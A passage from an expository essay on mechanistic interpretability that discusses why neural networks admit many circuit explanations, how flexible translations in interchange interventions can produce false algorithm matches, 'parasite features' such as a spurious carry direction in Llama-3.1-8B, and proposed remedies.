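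Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease was not significant beyond four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

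Language models are too large to search this way, but a small part of one can be searched. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions with a hidden intermediate step, including one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer "Scar". In three small models, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and gave them the values they have when the model is asked only for the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then favoured the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", over the right one. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the change. This count is based on the models' scores for the two answers. Yavuz did not check these subsets by having the models write out their answers.

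Two separate groups that can each change an answer may be compatible explanations, because the model may contain several routes to that answer. In the repair agent, for example, either the symptoms or the hypothesis was enough. The two readings of the XOR neuron conflict more directly, because they give different meanings to the same number.

### Translations that do the network's work

To match a network with an algorithm, researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate values. They then make matching swaps in both, called interchange interventions, and count how often the outputs agree. A score of 100 per cent seems to prove that the network carries out the algorithm.

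Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it is not. If the translation can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
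- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.

For example, since each activation identifies its input, a lookup table can list the algorithm's intermediate value for that input. For each swap, it can also list an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The table then contains all the algorithm's steps, and the network contributes only distinct activations and a way to produce each output.

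Sutter and colleagues found that such translations can also be learned in practice. They used sentences like "Anna and Tom found a key, and Tom gave it to", which should end in "Anna". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With a flexible translation, the algorithm matched language models with random weights 100 per cent of the time, although these models couldn't do the task. Despite the perfect match, it would be false to say that such a model works by checking the order of the names.

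### Restricting the translation

One reply is to allow only simple translations. Many researchers allow only linear ones, which can rotate or stretch the space of activations but can't hold a large lookup table. This may help. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, a linear translation came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task. But the restriction assumes that the network stores its concepts linearly, and several studies suggest that some concepts are stored differently. Relaxing the restriction to find those concepts risks finding algorithms that aren't there, a problem the paper calls the non-linear representation dilemma.

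Another restriction is that each intermediate value must have a separate part of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network a value is represented. Displaying a chain of layers requires that information, because the display implies that one concept was active in one layer and the next concept in another.

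Even linear translations can produce a step that the model doesn't take. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) illustrates this with an absurd grammar rule in which a man "is" and a woman "are". Suppose one number in a language model records the subject's gender (−2 for a man, 2 for a woman) and has no effect on the verb. Another number controls the verb, with −1 giving "is" and 1 giving "are". The two values are (−2, −1) for a sentence about one man and (2, −1) for a sentence about one woman, so the model correctly writes "is" in both.

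Now suppose the translation picks out the diagonal direction, along which both numbers rise together. The woman's sentence lies further along this diagonal, so giving the man's sentence her position raises both of his numbers by 2, from (−2, −1) to (0, 1). The model then writes "are" because the intervention has carried a difference in gender over to the number that controls the verb. The model never does this itself, so it would be wrong to conclude that the subject's gender controls the verb.

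The researchers found such a "parasite feature" for this rule in a real language model, and another for a much more believable step, carrying the one in two-digit addition. In Llama-3.1-8B, they used a slightly extended rotation to find two directions in the activations that seemed to hold the carry, and changing them shifted the answer by ten, as expected. But when the researchers removed both directions, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use these directions to add, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may still represent a carry in some other form.

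A map of the activations also helped expose the problem. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output, whereas a single direction can do both for a real feature, such as the one that links "keys" with "are".

### New predictions and several useful explanations

In a second reply, Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any translation, since the translation does give a person control over the network. But they hold that such a claim need not explain anything, because a good explanation should predict what the system does in new circumstances.

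Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who is shown two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the ability should carry over when arrows replace the faces. If it doesn't, the middle step did not represent sameness in general. They also cite research by Huang and others, who located such steps in language models using only linear translations, which helped to predict the models' behaviour on altered versions of a task.

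Testing on new examples exposes some of the false matches. When Sutter and Minder's group trained a flexible translation on one set of names, it failed on another. But new examples of the same kind aren't always enough. The false carry worked even on sums that the researchers had kept out of training, and they found reason to doubt it only when they removed the supposed step. Researchers should therefore test an explanation with inputs and interventions that differ from those used to find it, especially ones for which a rival explanation predicts a different result.

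A third reply is to accept that several explanations can be useful. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* draws a comparison with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. The paper also considers choosing the simplest explanation, but simplicity could not single one out in its experiments, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise good explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that explanations depend on the chosen level of detail, so there must be more than one. At the finest level, the explanation is the whole network, which is not helpful.

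Usefulness can justify choosing one explanation over another when the two are compatible. "It suspected malware" and "it suspected malware in the operating system" can both be true accounts of the same repair. Usefulness is a less persuasive reason to choose between the two readings of the XOR neuron, because it doesn't make a wrong prediction acceptable. Someone told that the neuron detects "neither input is 1" would expect the same activation whether one input is 1 or both are, and would be wrong.

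### What more evidence could settle

For any given input, the neurons of a small network take particular values in a particular order, and a program can save them all. It is still unclear how to translate these values into named steps. Further interventions can rule out some candidate translations, though several may remain. By contrast, even a complete description of the qubit's state after the first step does not give it a value of 0 or 1. Measuring the qubit would produce one of those values but would also change what happens next.

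The two cases therefore need different displays. For a network, the display can present one reading with the translation and tests that support it, and mention another reading that also passes the tests if it would lead the reader to expect something different. For the quantum agent, showing one of the two routes as the path taken would make up a step. The display could instead show the starting clip, the evolution and the probability of each action. If it shows a path with history-dependent steps, it should label the path as one way of describing the process, since the memoryless description with negative weights fits the same qubit equally well.
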